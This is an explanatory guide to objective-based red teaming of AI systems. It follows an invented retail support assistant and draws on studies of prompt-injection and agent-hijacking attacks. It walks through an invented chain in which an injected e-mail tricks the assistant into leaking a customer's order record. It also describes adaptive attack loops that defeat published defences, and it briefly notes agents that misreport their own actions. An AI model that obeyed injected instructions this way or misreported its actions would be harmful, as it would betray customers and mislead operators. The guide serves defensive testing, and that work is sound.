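# Objective-based adversarial testing of AI systems before and after launch

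## What objective-based testing is and where it comes from

Objective-based adversarial testing checks whether an attacker could make an AI system produce a particular harmful outcome. The organisers choose one outcome that an attacker would want, such as a payment to someone not entitled to it. A red team, the people or programs playing the attacker, then tries to cause that outcome by any method the rules allow, and succeeds only if it happens. The team may coax the system in conversation, plant a document for it to read, exploit an ordinary software bug, or combine several such steps.

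In a checklist penetration test, by contrast, the testers take a fixed list of weakness types, try each one, and report on each. Both methods are older than today's AI products, and objective-based testing came to AI from armies and banks. It came under the name "red teaming", which people in AI now use for so many activities that readers can no longer tell from the name alone what the testers did.

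### Models, systems and an invented example

Such a test targets an AI system, which is more than a model. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between the two terms was often ambiguous. They propose that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters (the numbers set by training), while a system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. According to a recital of the EU AI Act, a model likewise needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. In a commercial product, these components usually include standing instructions from the operator (the "system prompt"), data sources, tools that the model can call, and filters that screen inputs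 or outputs.

The difference between a model and the system built around it has already mattered in court. Sun and colleagues report that a Chinese court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the system's developer rather than the underlying model, because components around the model had drawn out the behaviour. A test of the model alone might well have missed that behaviour.

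The example assistant is an invented support agent for a retailer. It chats with customers and reads e-mail sent to the support address, so strangers can put text in front of the model through either channel. It can look up order records, which hold information a stranger might like to read. It also consults a store of help articles and treats them as reliable, so anyone who can edit them has some influence over it. Its refund tool lets it pay customers back up to $200.

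Attackers can manipulate a system like this through text in two well-known ways. In a jailbreak, the attacker types an input that gets the model to give help its developer wants it to refuse. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the system reads, so that it acts against its user or operator, and doesn't need to use the chat at all. With the example assistant, an e-mail that looks like a complaint could contain a passage telling the assistant to issue a refund. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)), classifies this as "indirect" prompt injection and reserves "direct" for cases in which the user types the overriding instructions.

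Injection works because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The retailer's standing instructions, the customer's question and a stranger's e-mail all reach it as text, and nothing reliably marks which text it should follow and which it should only read. NIST compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs commands that someone has disguised as data.

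### From war games to banks

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the red and blue team colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s, with teams that played the attacker against classified systems.

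Another tradition developed alongside this one. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Defense Department set up red team units to guard against groupthink, and a training centre at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. This kind of red team can do its whole job by arguing. Majumdar and colleagues think this is what red teaming is for, and they complain that security and AI teams have reduced it to capturing clever "gotcha" flags. Their warning about scope seems right, because a team told to obtain a fraudulent refund will not ask whether the retailer should let software issue refunds at all. But a product manager will find it harder to dismiss a refund that actually went to the wrong person than an argument that this could happen.

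In computer security, red teaming still mostly meant imitating an enemy. NIST's glossary defines a *red team* as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack, and a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. The second definition comes close to stating an objective, because it describes the damage in terms of the organisation's work.

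Financial regulators have made objective-based testing a formal procedure. British regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, an independent intelligence firm draws up evidence-based profiles of attackers with a plausible interest in the institution and turns them into scenarios, which a testing firm then acts out. Before the test, the regulator and the institution agree on "compromise actions", the specific harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability that the testers will attempt. Under the Bank's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, both the scenarios and the test plan incorporate these actions. The testers work on live production systems unless doing so would be illegal or unethical. An assessment takes nine to twelve months on average, including about fourteen weeks for the penetration testing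 phase.

The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks developed a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which the ECB published in May 2018. The current edition, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), explains that ordinary penetration tests were not enough because they examine technical weaknesses, often in one system in isolation, and do not simulate a targeted attack on the whole institution, including its staff and procedures. Under TIBER-EU, the institution therefore sets at least one "flag", an objective that the testers must strive to achieve, for each system in scope. Testers may use any part of the institution's computing infrastructure to get in or to reach other systems. The defenders do not know that a test is under way, and the test has no pass or fail result.

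An objective-based exercise on an AI system needs little more than a specified kind of attacker, a fixed goal and the freedom to choose how to reach it. The ECB acknowledges that such exercises can't fully imitate real attacks. Hired testers are more constrained because they have a deadline and a contract, while real attackers may prepare for months and ignore the law.

The term "penetration test" doesn't specify whether testers will pursue a goal or work down a list, so buyers have to ask. The Bank of England describes CBEST as intelligence-led *penetration testing*, and EU law uses the term threat-led *penetration tests*, although both schemes work towards objectives. A UK government skills page, *Penetration testing*, defines it as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security with the tools an adversary might use, which doesn't imply a list.

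### The quarrel over "AI red teaming"

AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" from cybersecurity, and it lost much of its original meaning. In August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models at the DEF CON hacker conference, in an event co-hosted by the White House. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the tasks included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem or give away a fake credit card number. Participants worked only by typing prompts. CSET reports that some experts consider this closer to stress-testing software than to traditional red teaming. It also lists risks that prompting alone does not cover, such as theft of the model itself or of data the model can reach through a plug-in.

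Other practitioners mean something much closer to CBEST. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the practice as emulating real-world attacks against end-to-end systems, which goes beyond safety benchmarks for the model. In Harguess and Ward's *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (2025), a red team engagement begins with a defined adversarial objective, such as extracting data or getting past guardrails, which is also used to decide when the mission is complete.

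The interviews in *Organization Matters* (2025) show the same range among people who do the work. Staff at outsourcing firms described simulating adversaries to find technical risks. A risk management expert described testing in advance to keep harmful content out of a system's output, which is close to content moderation. One interviewee worked on a team of four in which each person monitored a different set of keywords.

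If the invented retailer announced that it had red-teamed the example assistant, readers couldn't tell from the announcement what its staff had done. They might have spent an afternoon in the chat window trying to make the assistant insult a customer, or three weeks working on the e-mail channel, the help articles and the refund tool until the assistant paid out money.

Official definitions of AI red teaming are broad. A 2023 US executive order defined it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, and NIST kept nearly the same wording in its 2025 glossary. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) called red teaming "strikingly vague" when described this broadly. The definition leaves open which flaws matter, who should look for them and with what resources, and what happens to the findings. They compared six public exercises, on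 models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and at DEF CON, and found no common answer to these questions. They accept red teaming as a "big-tent idea", but argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They had evidence only from what companies chose to disclose, and acknowledge that private practice may be better.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) finds that AI red teaming still lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use a single term for red teaming, adversarial testing and jailbreaking. They object that studies often move directly from a loose notion such as "safety" to attack methods and success rates, without specifying what the rates measure.

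Part of the disagreement is about aims, which better definitions would not resolve. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes the main purpose of existing practice as coverage, meaning a comprehensive view of everything harmful that a model or system might do. An exercise with one objective deliberately gives up coverage. This is a drawback, but asking testers for breadth does not guarantee it. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with limited time kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. A stated objective at least lets readers see what the testers were looking for and what they did not test.

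### Objective or list, once or repeated

"Objective-based" describes what the testers aim at. How often they do it is a separate matter, and the term is easy to misread on this point, because people often recommend goal-led testing and continuous testing in the same breath. A one-off exercise, done once and usually just before launch with no planned repeat, can follow an objective or a list. So can a programme that runs for years. The retailer could choose any of four arrangements for the example assistant (all invented):

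| | Once | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | Before launch, a red team spends two weeks trying to obtain a refund that the retailer does not owe. The retailer plans no repeat. | A red team attempts the same fraudulent refund every quarter, and again whenever the retailer changes the model. |
| **List** | Before launch, a security firm works through a fixed list of weakness types and reports on each. The retailer plans no repeat. | The firm works through its list every year and after each major change. |

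There are real examples of each. The review by Feffer and colleagues classes Anthropic's red teaming for national-security risks as both a single round and a case with a specific objective, though that objective is looser than obtaining a fraudulent refund. TIBER-EU tests pursue flags and are normally repeated every three years, which EU law now also sets as the maximum interval for the financial firms it covers. Harguess and Ward describe a one-time test based on a list, in which researchers asked a language model about a series of forbidden subjects, from drug-making to money laundering, and got partial answers to some reworded requests. They also recommend regular scans for known weaknesses as models and data change, which means working through a list on a schedule. Ordinary penetration tests can recur too. UKHSA's *Penetration testing*, a standard for software teams at Britain's health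 security agency, requires one before first release, at least one a year after that, and another after any significant change of architecture.

Much AI red teaming fits neither row. Among the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, broad targets such as "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific objectives. A team given a broad target has no list to finish and no outcome to reach. In some of those exercises, teams worked in several rounds and used early results to decide where to look next. This was repeated exploration, and a buyer who wanted to know whether the refund tool was safe would still have had to commission a test with that objective.

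## How it differs from a checklist penetration test

Suppose the invented retailer hires a security firm to test the example assistant twice, with the same budget each time. In the first test, the firm works through a published list of weakness types. In the second, its only objective is to obtain another customer's order record.

### Two catalogues for testers

The firm can use an existing list instead of writing its own. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the ten most critical security risks for applications built on large language models. The current edition, published in August 2026, includes attack scenarios and remedies for each risk (OWASP, 2026). Testers still have to decide what to try under each entry.

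The OWASP ranking rests mostly on opinion. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, practitioners' votes count for three quarters of the ranking and 7,714 recorded incidents count for the rest. The voters put prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the risk.

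MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a larger catalogue called ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques adversaries use against AI systems, and of ways to counter them. ATLAS's techniques are actions an attacker takes, unlike OWASP's entries, which are kinds of risk. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, and users can filter its techniques by maturity to separate emerging threats from established ones. The latest phase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE and its partners have also begun writing playbooks for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

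A checklist tester can tick off the techniques in ATLAS, and a red team can take ideas from it and use its terms to label the steps of an attack. But *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) points out that a catalogue of techniques doesn't define when an attack on the whole system has succeeded. In an objective-based exercise, the attack succeeds when the red team achieves the objective.

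### The example assistant on the OWASP list

After the first test, the firm might report the following (all invented; the entries and their order are OWASP's):

| OWASP entry | What the firm tried | Finding and rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Sent 60 stored injection texts by chat and e-mail | Three changed the style of a reply; none set off a tool. Low |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Asked in chat for other customers' orders | The assistant refused every time. No finding |
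| 3. Excessive agency (more functions, permissions or autonomy than the job needs) | Compared the assistant's permissions with its job | The lookup tool opens any order and leaves the identity check to the model. Low, because the model always checked |
| 4. Supply chain | Listed the outside models and software in use | One outdated library. Low |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | Asked who can alter training data | The retailer trains no models. Not applicable |
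| 6. Unbounded consumption | Sent very long and repeated requests | No spending cap per customer. Medium |
| 7. Misinformation | Asked 40 questions about shop policy | Two wrong return deadlines. Medium |
| 8. Hidden context exposure (instructions and tool descriptions not meant for users) | Asked the assistant about its tools | It described each tool and its inputs. Informational |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the search layer that retrieves text for the model) | Checked who can add to the help articles | Thirty employees can edit them without review. Low |
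| 10. Improper output handling | Tried to get working code into a reply | The chat window showed it as plain text. No finding |

No finding rates above medium. The retailer would sensibly start with the spending cap and the return deadlines, and might leave the lookup tool alone for months. The checklist's second entry covers the same harm as the second test, and the assistant passed that entry. The testers asked for other people's orders, the assistant refused, and they moved on because they had eight more entries to cover.

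OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for agentic applications, which are systems that act through tools. Invicti advises using both lists for any product that comes close to that description. The assistant issues refunds, so a thorough firm would have had twenty entries to work through.

### One stranger's order record

For the second test, the firm's red team works on a copy of the system filled with made-up customers. It plays an outsider who can shop, chat and send e-mail. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend beginning with what the system is supposed to achieve and working backward to the behaviour that could defeat it. The red team reasons that an order record can leave the system only through the lookup tool, so it needs to find out what the tool requires and who can set it off. The exercise then goes like this (also invented):

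1. The team asks the assistant, in chat, what it can do. The assistant describes the lookup tool, which needs only an order number.
2. The team buys two cheap items a minute apart and gets consecutive order numbers. It can now guess a stranger's.
3. It asks for the stranger's order in chat. The assistant wants the e-mail address on the order and won't continue without it.
4. The team turns to e-mail and hides instructions in what looks like a routine complaint. Stored injection texts fail. The team rewrites the message after each reply, and the 38th version, which makes the identity check look already complete, gets through.
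5. The assistant looks up the order and e-mails the stranger's name, address and purchases to the red team.

The checklist report already listed three of the weaknesses in this attack chain: the assistant readily described its tools (rated informational), the lookup tool had wide access (low), and the assistant sometimes obeyed injected text (low). Each rating was defensible on its own, but together the three weaknesses let anyone with an e-mail account read customers' orders. The report omitted the consecutive order numbers because they are an ordinary web flaw and OWASP's list for language-model applications has no entry for them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teams can test systems more thoroughly if they also consider the non-AI parts.

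OWASP does recognise that risks combine. According to Invicti, it treats hidden context exposure as an amplifier of other risks and rates its severity from informational to critical, depending on what an attacker can do next. A tester who checks each entry separately has to guess what an attacker could do next, whereas the red team found out by continuing the attack.

Knowing the whole chain also lets the retailer see where to break it. If the lookup tool itself refused any order that didn't belong to a verified sender, the last step would fail however persuasive the e-mail was. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) analysed attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in this way. It matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques, diagrammed the sequence and identified the "chokepoint" techniques on which the attackers relied.

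The exercise also leaves much unexamined. Suppose the team reached its objective on the fourth day and stopped. It never tried to plant instructions in a help article, run up the retailer's computing bill or slip code into a reply. A second route to the same record may remain open after the repair. The retailer has learned nothing about fraudulent refunds, which would need a separate objective. The team also wouldn't have reported the wrong return deadlines, since it had no use for them. That last gap is easy to underrate. Invicti reports that OWASP's voters ranked misinformation near the bottom of the list, although it ranked near the top in the incident record.

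### The two tests side by side

| | Checklist penetration test | Objective-based exercise |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | A list of weakness types | One harmful outcome and an assumed attacker |
| **Coverage** | Every entry on the list, and little outside it | Whatever lies on the routes the team tries, listed or not |
| **Depth** | Usually enough to show that a weakness exists | Far enough to cause the harm, if the team can |
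| **Stopping point** | The last entry | The objective or the deadline |
| **Report** | A finding and a rating for each entry | An attack chain, or an account of the routes that failed |
| **Repeatability** | High, if the firm keeps its test inputs | High for a recorded chain, low for the search that found it |

Allahbakhsh and colleagues say the report on an objective-driven test should state the attacker's assumed access, the objective, the channel and sequence of actions, what the system did, and why that violated the objective. It should also give the number of trials, the success rate, the likely damage, and the remedy.

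They distinguish five possible results, illustrated here with the example assistant. If the red team's e-mail works reliably enough, the result is a confirmed penetration. If it works only when replies go out without an employee's approval, the penetration is conditional. An e-mail that makes the assistant answer in rhyme but never opens an order shows only susceptibility. If the assistant gives a wrong return deadline without an attacker causing it, that is a fault in the model's quality, which a different department may need to handle. If all the team's attempts fail, it has observed no penetration under the conditions it tested, which doesn't establish that the system is secure. They argue for this scheme through a worked example and don't measure whether testers who follow it find more.

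A successful attack is easier to repeat than the search that found it. Another firm could resend the 60 stored texts next year and compare the counts, and it could replay the successful e-mail. But a different team looking for a route to the order record would try different things, and no standard method exists to make the teams search the same way. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that earlier literature reviews found red teaming of generative AI to be fragmented and to lack standardised methods.

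### Stored attacks and adapted ones

The firm used existing injection texts in the checklist test, while the red team in the exercise made an adaptive attack, which is developed against a particular system using that system's responses. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, released an early measurement of the difference in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025.

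CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test environment from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each trial, a user gives an agent a legitimate task. While working on it, the agent encounters data containing an attack that directs it to perform a malicious "injection task". If the agent performs the injection task, the attacker has hijacked it. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best models on AgentDojo at resisting hijacking.

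The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of attempts, which made this model look fairly safe. CAISI's staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and tested them on held-out workspace tasks, so an attack could not score well merely by fitting the tasks used to develop it. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of attempts. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggested to CAISI that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of the environment they are attacking.

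CAISI also added injection tasks in which the hijacked agent would run a program from an untrusted address, steal data in bulk or send personalised phishing e-mails. Across five injection tasks, the average success rate was 57%, but the rate varied widely by task. Attackers could often get the agent to download and run a malicious script, which could open the way to many other attacks. They seldom got it to send away the user's largest files, delete them and demand a ransom. CAISI warns that a low success rate is no reason to neglect such a task, since it would do much more damage than an innocuous e-mail to a stranger. (When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%; a later section explains this effect of repetition.) An exercise with one objective concerns a single harm, so it avoids averaging over unlike harms.

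Anthropic replaced that model long ago, so neither 11% nor 81% describes a current product. Newer models resist attacks better, but not completely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 later models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They broke every model, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Those rates aren't comparable with CAISI's 81%, because they count every attempt, including failed drafts, while CAISI's figure is for the best finished attack.

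In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences add wording to the prompt, such as a repeat of the user's request after the untrusted text. Others train the model on known attacks, filter its inputs or outputs, or plant a secret signal and check whether it is lost when the model processes the untrusted text.

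All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker writes candidate texts, scores the system's response to each, and uses the most promising ones to write the next batch. In the "search" version, one language model writes the candidates and another grades the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries to the target. Another version trains the attacking model by reinforcement learning, and a third uses the target's internal calculations to choose which words to change. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants carried out the same steps by hand.

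The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, but attacks found by search succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed in every case. PIGuard did better than the other filters but still let through 71% of attacks. Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that the attacks had not merely fooled the scoring.

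The most telling result for anyone who buys checklist tests may be the one for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. AgentDojo's standard attack text never succeeded against it, so a firm that sent only that text would have found nothing. The search attack succeeded in 75% of cases, and in those cases the first success took a median of 58 queries.

The study acknowledges several limits. Its rates can't be compared across defences because the tests differed. The attackers had ample computing power and in some cases full knowledge of the defence, so the results show that these defences can fail but are weaker evidence of how soon an ordinary criminal would get past them. The search attack also skipped designs such as CaMeL, in which the system plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. An attack on such a design was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, although these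 designs suit only a limited set of tasks. This supports the repair proposed for the example assistant, because that repair removes an attack route and doesn't depend on the model recognising a trick.

CAISI and Nasr et al. both compared old attacks with new ones, not checklist tests with objective-based ones. A firm could keep all ten OWASP headings and still write new attacks under the first, but that would leave less time for the other nine. The invented firm had to split one budget across ten entries, so it sent its 60 texts and went on to the next entry, while the red team could spend its whole budget on one outcome.

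### When a checklist is the better choice

A checklist can catch problems that an organisation would not have thought to look for. Whoever chooses an objective has to know which harm to worry about, and the retailer might never have thought of its computing bill. A new product probably also has several simple faults of this kind. A red team would exploit the first one it found and stop, and the retailer would have paid for a skilled search to find something that a routine check would have caught. Majumdar and colleagues, who want red teams to do more ambitious work, note that much of what is now called red teaming could be structured and automated.

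A checklist is also more useful to auditors. Security teams use the OWASP lists to document AI risk for auditors and boards, according to *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a glossary entry from the vendor CyberSaint. OWASP has mapped its ten risks to nine other security frameworks and taxonomies, including ATLAS, according to an SC Media article produced with OWASP, so an organisation can file the results with the rest of its security records. "No finding" beside an entry is evidence that somebody checked for that risk. The report on an objective-based exercise may not mention the help articles at all.

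Checklist results are also easier to compare from year to year, as long as the list and the tests stay the same. The 2026 OWASP edition replaced "system prompt leakage" with the broader "hidden context exposure", and it widened "improper output handling" and moved it from fifth place to tenth. A retailer that wants to know whether its assistant has improved should keep last year's tests and add the new ones separately.

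Lists can also narrow people's attention. A red teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* described team discussions that never went beyond the assigned keywords, because the team had no broader goal to discuss.

The main objection to objective-based exercises is that their results depend on who does them. The public competition against 13 models supports this objection. Dziemian and colleagues believe that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. They identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and four of the five each came from a single person. The most successful family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A red team without the right person might have missed such attacks and given the company a reassuring report.

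The objection that results depend on the testers' skill applies much more to failures than to successes. If a red team obtains a stranger's order record, the record is obtainable, however skilled the team is. If the team fails, the reader needs to know how experienced the testers were, how long they had and what they could access. Checklist results also depend on skill, though less visibly. A checklist would put both CAISI's 11% and its 81% under "prompt injection", and a reader who saw only the 11% would not know that better attackers could have reached 81%.

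Organisers can reduce the dependence by using more people. Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the search attack on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two had lower success rates than the search. The comparison favours the crowd because hundreds of people took part, while the search ran once per scenario. Still, a buyer could ask for an automated search as a minimum and hire people to improve on it.

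Less expert testers can also reuse attacks that skilled testers have written and saved. Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, and these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Testers would need to run each attack several times, because an attack didn't always work again even on the model it was first used against.

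### Which test to commission

The choice depends mainly on what the system can do and what the organisation already knows about it.

- **A checklist alone** is enough for a system that can't take consequential actions or reach private data. It is also the sensible first step for any product that nobody has tested.
- **An objective-based exercise alone** makes sense when recent checklist results still apply, the organisation has fixed the faults they revealed, and one particular harm still worries it.
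- **Both, with the checklist first,** suit a system that takes in text from strangers and can move money, disclose private records or do something irreversible.

The example assistant belongs in the last group. The retailer should commission the checklist test, fix the faults it reveals, and then pay for one exercise on order records and another on refunds.

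## Setting the objective, the reach and the rules

The invented retailer wants one exercise on order records and another on refunds. The organisers first have to turn each topic into an objective that a red team can either achieve or fail to achieve. To do this, they need to work out what the retailer could lose, who would want it, what access that person would have, which outcome to test, and how to recognise success.

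Guides differ on how early to set objectives. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists setting objectives and scope as the first step and understanding the system as the second. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (version 1.10, March 2025) has the team study the system before describing any risk. The difference is partly one of wording, because OWASP's "objectives" include compliance and risk requirements that an organisation knows before it studies the system. But a team can't choose a realistic harmful outcome without knowing what the system holds and what its tools can do, so the Japanese order works better for objective-based testing.

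### From a risk to a plan of attack

The institute's planners trace how information flows between the model and the other components, and list what an attacker might want from each. They also consider seven concerns, including privacy, security, misinformation and toxic output, and decide how much each matters for the system. A system that handles no personal information does not need a high standard of privacy protection. For the example assistant, the risks are to customers' records, the retailer's money, and the safety of anyone who acts on its advice.

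The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests inventing typical users to work out who would want these things. In an annex to the guide, it does this for a chatbot that answers questions from a company's internal documents. The possible attackers include disgruntled or departing employees and managers curious about other departments, and the possible victims include new staff who rely on the answers. For the example assistant, the attackers might be a fraudster who collects names and addresses, a customer who has missed the return deadline, and an employee with a grudge. The fraudster can use chat and e-mail, the customer also has an account, and the employee can edit the help articles.

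The team then writes risk scenarios, each of which describes where a threat could arise and what damage would follow. Three roles matter most:

- The attack planner proposes weak points and ways to exploit them, and usually carries out the attacks later. The institute wants this person to be independent of the system's managers.
- The domain expert knows the business or profession in which the system works. For a medical system this could be a doctor or a health lawyer; for the example assistant it would be someone who handles refund disputes.
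- The system owner, whom the institute calls the development and provision manager, explains the design, supplies the test environment, judges the damage to the business and is responsible for repairs.

Data scientists and security staff help to judge whether an attack is feasible. The system owner is in an awkward position, because they both find the budget and manage the effect on the release date. An owner under pressure to launch could unintentionally steer the team towards a harmless objective. The institute recommends that senior management oversee the exercise, and it would be sensible for a senior manager, not the owner, to approve the final objective.

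The annex gives a simple way to choose among scenarios. The team scores each from 1 to 3 for feasibility and from 1 to 3 for impact, then adds the two scores. A total of 5 or 6 is high, 3 or 4 is medium and 2 is low. An attack gets 3 for feasibility if it needs only common tools and known techniques, and 1 if it needs new techniques or special privileges. A direct leak of confidential information gets 3 for impact.

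This sum can give a harmful attack the same score as a minor one. If the employee with a grudge made the assistant give advice that injured someone, the impact would be 3, but the attack needs editing rights, so its feasibility might be 1. Getting the assistant to describe its own tools has an impact of 1 and a feasibility of 3. Both total 4. The sum also depends on a guess about feasibility, which the exercise is meant to replace with evidence. CAISI's results with newly written attacks show how wrong such a guess can be. The institute presents the calculation only as an example. An organisation choosing a single objective would do better to rank scenarios by damage and use feasibility to choose between those with similar damage.

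It should also record what it leaves out. In the annex's example, the institute considered a scenario in which the chatbot shows people documents they have no right to open, but left it out because the environment it tested did not manage access rights. That reason would no longer apply once someone introduced access rights.

The attack planner develops one or more attack scenarios from each chosen risk scenario. Each attack scenario specifies the environment, the point of entry and the combination of techniques. The institute divides the problem into three parts: getting harmful input past the filters or into material the system reads, making the model produce harmful output, and getting that output past any later checks so that it does damage. To obtain the order records, an attacker would have to get an e-mail to the model with its hidden instructions intact, make the model look up another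 customer's order, and have the reply sent to the attacker's mailbox.

The organisers should take the objective from the risk scenario, not the attack scenario. If the retailer made "use an e-mail to trigger the lookup tool" the objective, the team would have to ignore an easier route through chat. Attack scenarios are starting guesses, and the institute expects testers to change them as they learn how the system responds. The team also checks each attack scenario for legal, ethical and social problems. If it decides not to run a high-risk scenario, the institute still wants the final report to mention it.

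### Writing the objective

Suppose the retailer's first draft reads: "See whether the assistant can be tricked into leaking customer data." A red team could claim success within a minute, because the assistant routinely gives customers the details of their own orders. It could also claim success with an address the model made up. The draft doesn't specify who the attacker is, so a tester with an administrator's password would count. It also sets no time limit, so a failed attempt could mean anything from two hours' work to two months' work.

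A testable objective has five parts:

1. **Attacker:** who this person is and what they want.
2. **Starting access:** what the attacker can see and use at the beginning.
3. **Outcome:** the harmful event, described without a method.
4. **Proof of success:** evidence that would convince someone who was not there.
5. **Budget:** the time and the number of attempts.

The left-hand objective below corrects the retailer's draft. All three are invented.

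| | Data theft | Unauthorised action | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | A fraudster who collects names and addresses | A customer who wants a refund after the return deadline | An employee with a grudge who wants to discredit the shop |
| **Starting access** | Chat, support e-mail and the ability to place orders | The same, plus an account with one order past the deadline | Editing rights to the help articles |
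| **Outcome** | The fraudster receives another customer's order record | The assistant issues a refund that the written policy forbids | The assistant tells a customer that a recalled heater is safe to use |
| **Proof of success** | A marker word stored only in that record appears in the team's chat or mailbox | The payment log shows the refund, and a refunds specialist confirms that the policy forbade it | A tester asks a fixed question in a new chat and gets this advice; two graders agree |
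| **Budget** | Ten working days and 1,000 messages | Five working days and 500 messages | Three working days and 30 edits, with ten chats after each |

The marker word rules out invented addresses. The payment log matters because an assistant's account of what it did may be wrong. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of AI agents by government bodies from nine jurisdictions, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Graders examined both the agent's tool calls and its final answer, and checked whether the two agreed. An agent that carried out a harmful task but said it had refused would fail that check.

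For harmful advice, the tester should also ask the fixed question before the red team edits anything. If the retailer's assistant already recommends the heater, it has a serious fault that no attacker caused.

The budget counts attempts as well as days because a model may respond differently to the same input. Nasr and colleagues' search attack on GPT-5 Mini often needed dozens of queries, so a team limited to 20 queries would have missed many of its successes. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises teams to set the success criteria and the number of repetitions beforehand. A team should also reserve some attempts for repeating its best attack. A later section covers the statistical question of how many repetitions support a conclusion.

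Organisers must also decide how firmly the team has to prove that an attack works. The institute distinguishes between indicating that an attack might work, giving evidence that it probably would, and confirming that it does. An objective-based exercise normally needs confirmation. If the last step would be illegal or dangerous even on a copy of the system, organisers can let the team stop one step earlier, for example with a payment instruction that is complete but not sent. They should then report the result as evidence of a probable loss rather than as an actual loss.

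### Choosing the reach

The objective specifies what the imagined attacker can touch. The organisers may give the red team the same reach or a wider one. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design Threat Models and Tools* illustrates the choice with a bank that hires people to test its security. Lockpicks may be essential for testing the building, but they could make employees suspicious and spoil a test of whether staff fall for a trick. The bank's choice of tools therefore limits which weaknesses the testers can find. The example assistant has four levels of reach, which the retailer can combine:

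| Reach | What it tends to find | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Public interface:** chat and e-mail, as a stranger | Faults that anyone could exploit | Little to set up, but the team spends much of its time learning how the system behaves |
| **Logged-in account:** a customer with past orders | Weak identity checks, misuse of refunds, access to other customers' orders | The retailer has to create accounts with believable histories |
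| **Source documents:** the help articles the assistant reads | Attacks through material that the assistant treats as reliable | The retailer needs a separate copy of the articles, and must restore it after each attempt |
| **Internal knowledge:** standing instructions, tool descriptions, code and logs | Flaws that an outsider would take a long time to discover, and the reasons attacks fail | Engineers' time, stricter confidentiality, and some attacks that no outsider could devise |

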